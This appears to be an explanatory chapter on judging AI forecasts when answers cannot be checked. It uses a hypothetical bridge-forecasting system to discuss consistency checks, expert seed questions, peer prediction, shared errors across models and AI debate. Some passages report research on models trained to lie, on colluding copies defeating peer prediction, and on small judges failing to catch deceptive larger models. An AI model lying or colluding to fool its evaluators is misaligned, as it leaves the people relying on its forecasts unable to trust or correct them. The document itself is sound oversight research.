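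To find out whether violations predict inaccuracy, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent figures. They then compared the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores on settled questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that violations rose exactly in step with inaccuracy:

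| Check | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) equals P(*A* and *B*) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second way of measuring violations gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks together. The check that caught Gantry's 35% and 30% is in the second row, so it is one of the weaker guides to overall accuracy. The check in the third row is more useful. Under that check, if Gantry gives a 30% chance of serious corrosion and a 50% chance of closure if there is serious corrosion, it should give a 15% chance of both happening.

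Some of the correlation exists because more capable models tend to do better at everything. The models' error rates on a general exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues had few forecasters to compare, and they left out any that did worse than always forecasting 50%.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next return would fall in various ranges. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score (rank correlation 0.91). But coherence varied about a hundredfold while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so large differences in coherence corresponded to small differences in accuracy.

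### What passing a consistency check leaves open

A program that assigns 50% to everything passes the first two checks in the table. It fails the third, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But a system can pass every check and still be badly wrong, like the coherent Gantry, which gave each of 50 bridges a 90% chance of passing when only five passed.

Real models show a milder version of this problem. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models for a probability directly and for the probabilities from which it could be calculated. The two most coherent models were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whose direct and calculated answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. But their direct answers missed the true probability by an average of 0.34 and 0.38 in log-odds, which is about eight or nine percentage points for a probability near 50%.

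The check was still useful for finding bad answers. Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. If an engineer has time to review only ten of Gantry's forecasts, she should review the ten with the largest gaps.

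There is no general rule for which of two conflicting figures to believe. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's figures were far apart, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answers had smaller errors on average.

Averaging the two figures removes the contradiction but may not improve the forecast that matters. If Gantry changes both figures to 32.5% and the bridge closes in 2029, its forecast for 2030 has become worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of repairing an AI forecaster's contradictions. A language model without special training removed all of them but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to reconcile the forecasts removed most of them and improved the score by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning behind each forecast, it improved the score by only 2.7%.

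### Seed questions

When nobody can check the answers, a panel of human experts presents the same difficulty as Gantry. Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights each expert by performance on seed questions from the same field. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* defines seed questions as ones that are closely related to the real questions and whose true values the study team knows or will learn during the study. Ideally, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the answer is unknown when the experts reply and becomes known afterwards.

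Suppose the department is about to demolish some old bridges. The head of maintenance first asks Gantry and three engineers how thick the remaining steel is in 20 of the girders. Each gives a low, a middle and a high figure for every girder. The true thickness should be below the low figure 5% of the time, above the high figure 5% of the time, and equally likely to be on either side of the middle figure. A crew then cuts the girders open and measures the steel.

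*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains the two scores. Informativeness measures how concentrated an expert's ranges are, compared with a neutral background range. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have results at least as far from the expected pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

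*N* is the number of seed questions, *pᵢ* is the share of true values that should fall in interval *i* (5%, 45%, 45% and 5% for the four intervals), and *sᵢ* is the share that did fall there. The symbol on the left of the inequality is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard approximation for this kind of test.

| | True values in the four intervals, out of 20 | Accuracy score |
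|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| Second engineer | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| Third engineer | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

An expert's weight is usually the product of the two scores. The third engineer's ranges were so narrow that half of the true values fell outside them. Even if the third engineer had twice the first engineer's informativeness score, the first engineer would get more than 3,000 times the third's weight.

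The main evidence for Cooke's method comes from a study by Eggstaff and colleagues. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”* summarizes the study. Eggstaff and colleagues divided the seed questions from each of 62 expert panels into two sets in every possible way. They calculated the experts' weights from one set, then used the other to compare the weighted panel with one that weighted its experts equally. The commentary presents the results as clear support for weighting by performance, though it was defending a study that had used Cooke's method.

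This validation covers new seed questions, not the questions the panels were set up to answer. Gantry's score on the girders may not carry over to forecasts of how fast the remaining steel will rust. So the head of maintenance needs some seed questions about change over time, such as how much steel a girder has lost since someone measured it ten years ago.

Experts' ratings of their own knowledge can't replace the seed questions, though they are easier to collect. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a study of American football forecasts in which participants who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" did slightly worse than media experts. This is only one study, and it doesn't show whether these participants did better than those who claimed less knowledge, which seed questions would have shown.

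### Paying for agreement

Without suitable seed questions, other people's answers may be the only thing to compare an answer with. The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. In Lehmann's example, the players see a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species but doubts that the other player does should just write "lynx". The scheme pays people to guess the common answer and keep any special knowledge to themselves.

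Peer prediction tries to fix this. Suppose two engineers separately survey a bridge that nobody can open up. They both know that 90% of such bridges are sound, and that a survey finds no problem on 90% of sound bridges and on 30% of unsound ones. The first engineer finds a problem, which lowers the chance that the bridge is sound to 56%. The chance that the second engineer found no problem is then 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.3, or about 64%. If the department pays for matching answers, the first engineer does better by hiding the problem.

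Under peer prediction, the department treats each report as a forecast of the other one. "Problem" counts as a 64% forecast that the other engineer will report no problem, and "no problem" counts as an 88% forecast, which is the correct figure for someone who found none. The payment is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. If the second engineer is honest, the first can expect:

| Report by the engineer who found a problem | Payment for matching | Payment under peer prediction |
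|---|---|---|
| "Problem" | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| "No problem" | 0.64 | 0.71 |

An engineer now gets more for reporting honestly. But if both engineers always report "no problem" without looking, each gets about 0.99, while two honest engineers average 0.87. When Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction on people in 2014, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. People who received a fixed payment were more truthful. Lehmann points out that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that telling the truth took no effort, which favored the fixed payment.

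The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the department to know the engineers' starting beliefs. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. If 25% of a panel says a bridge is unsound and the panel typically predicted 10%, that answer earns ln(0.25/0.10), or about 0.92. "Sound" earns ln(0.75/0.90), or about −0.18. This can reward a minority with special knowledge, but panel members can still coordinate their answers. Most experiments simply told participants that honest answers would earn more, so Lehmann thinks they tested that statement rather than the scoring method.

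Reciprocal scoring pays people for predicting the median forecast of another group. In a trial that Lehmann reviews, Ezra Karger and coauthors randomly assigned 1,284 people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against outcomes, or no payment for accuracy. People under reciprocal scoring forecast about as accurately as those under ordinary scoring, and more accurately than those not paid for accuracy. However, they were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom the researchers had scored against real outcomes. The result may not hold for two groups that only predict each other.

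Someone can also be good at predicting other people's forecasts and still be wrong. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines this skill among participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. The top fifth of superforecasters at predicting others' forecasts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The good predictors may have understood the opposing arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose view was close to the majority's would have found the majority easy to predict.

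Lehmann doesn't yet recommend any of these schemes for use in science, policy or business, because the evidence for them is thin and participants rarely understand them. If the department can afford to open up even one bridge in 50, chosen at random after the reports are in, it would do better to pay everyone by their Brier score on that bridge, which rewards honesty whatever the others do.

### Copies of one model

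Two copies of Gantry can defeat peer prediction without any planning. Suppose each copy assesses a bridge from photographs as accurately as an engineer who surveys it, but the copies always make the same mistakes. They would average 0.92 under the scheme above, more than the two honest engineers, even though the second copy adds no information to the first.

One report of "no problem" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, in favor of the bridge being sound. Two independent reports have a ratio of 9, which would raise the head of maintenance's belief from 90% to 98.8%. If the reports come from copies that always agree, the ratio is still 3 whether there are two copies or a hundred, which would raise the belief to only 96.4%.

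Peer prediction can be effective against a single liar. To score answers this way, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had a small language model estimate the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. If the estimate rises from 10% to 40%, the answer it read scores ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. In their training experiment, the participants were four copies of one model, and they told one copy to deceive. Training on these scores restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when they trained it to lie, even though the small model had only 135 million parameters.

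That setup suits the method because the three honest copies give the small model answers to compare with the liar's. If all four had believed the same falsehood, their answers would have predicted each other very well. The theorems cover a participant who lies while the others are honest, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion mostly to later research.

### Using different models

The head of maintenance could instead compare Gantry with systems from other companies, but those systems may make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from a company called Writer. On one large set of test questions, when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

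Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both accept a share

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two systems each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them, and if the systems are copies, both accept 10%. With an error correlation of 0.36, the joint rate is 4.2%. Choosing a less similar partner, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers the joint rate to 3.3%. Keeping the similar partner but halving its error rate lowers the joint rate to 2.9%.

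Experimental results match this arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with classifiers that used the models' internal activity to label claims true or false. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. The researchers also used the models' own answers on three other sets of claims. Between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair agreed on was false, depending on the set.

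A consistency check can expose some of these shared errors. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, the contradiction reveals their shared mistake without an answer key. But if both accept only the false claim, the check can't distinguish their shared mistake from agreement on the truth.

### Testing the judge

She could have two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge instead of counting votes. Before relying on the judge's verdicts, she should test the judge on questions whose answers she knows and the judge doesn't.

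She can also use the demolished bridges to test whether debates help. For each bridge, she tosses a coin to decide which system argues that it was sound and which argues that it wasn't. An engineer who hasn't seen the measurements reads the debate and the inspection file, then gives a probability that the bridge was sound. A second engineer of similar skill gives a probability using only the file, and the two swap roles for half of the bridges. If the Brier score is 0.14 with debates and 0.20 without them, the debates helped.

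She should also look separately at the bridges where the more persuasive system had to argue for the wrong answer. If the engineers did worse on those bridges with the debate than without it, a persuasive system can mislead them, and on a real question she won't know whether the more persuasive system is arguing for the right answer.

The judge needs testing against debaters as capable as the ones it will judge. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, language models acting as judges were worse than random guessing at spotting dishonest answers from models five to 20 times their size. Adding more AI judges may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

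The judge should ignore how confident the debaters are. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between pairs drawn from ten models. After every speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. Since one side wins each debate, these estimates should average 50%, but they averaged 73% after the opening speeches and 83% by the end. In 62% of the debates, both final estimates were 75% or higher. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their final estimates averaged 57%. Newer models may do better.

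A judge who did well on the demolished bridges may not do as well in debates about a bridge's condition in 2056. If the two systems share a mistaken belief about how steel rusts, neither will challenge it, and the judge may never learn that the belief is open to dispute.

### Acting without a check

Suppose Gantry gives a bridge a 10% chance of needing replacement within 30 years. Its related forecasts are consistent, and its girder forecasts were fairly accurate, but none of this establishes that 10% is right. The head of maintenance still has to decide what to do with the bridge.

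She should start by widening the range she takes seriously. If Gantry had forecast a quantity, such as the thickness of a girder in 2056, she could use the seed questions to decide how much to widen it. Suppose its 90% ranges contained the true thickness for only 12 of the 20 girders. She could stretch every range around its midpoint by the same factor until 18 of the 20 true values fell inside, then stretch the 2056 range by that factor too. This is probably the least she should do, because errors tend to be larger for forecasts further into the future. Since Gantry gave a probability instead, she can look at how often similar bridges have needed replacement and how much the available forecasts differ. Suppose this leads her to consider anything from 5% to 40%.

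She can then look for an action that makes sense across the whole range. Suppose strengthening the bridge now costs $2 million and prevents the need for replacement, which would cost $10 million. Alternatively, she could install sensors for $300,000. They would catch 80% of serious deterioration early enough for the department to strengthen the bridge then, at the same price. Ignoring inflation and false alarms, the expected costs are:

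| Chance of needing replacement | Do nothing | Install sensors | Strengthen now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.50 million | $0.48 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $1.00 million | $0.66 million | $2 million |
| 40% | $4.00 million | $1.74 million | $2 million |

Sensors are the cheapest choice for any probability between about 5% and 47%, so she doesn't need to know whether Gantry's 10% is right. She can also still strengthen the bridge later if she installs them. The decision now depends on the claim that the sensors catch 80% of serious deterioration. She shouldn't rely on Gantry for that claim, but she can test it on bridges whose condition engineers already know.

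Sometimes every option is hard to undo. She may have to buy the land beside the bridge this month or permanently lose the only site for a replacement, because the owner is about to sell. If buying makes sense at 40% but not at 10%, and she can't narrow the range, she should set Gantry's figure aside. Instead of treating the chance as 50%, she can use the replacement rate for similar bridges and the safety margin that the department applied before it had Gantry.

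Gantry may be right, in which case setting its figure aside could mean wasting money on the land. She should still record the 10% with its date so that someone can eventually score it, but leave it out of the table of tested forecasts she sends to the finance office, where it would look as reliable as the rest.
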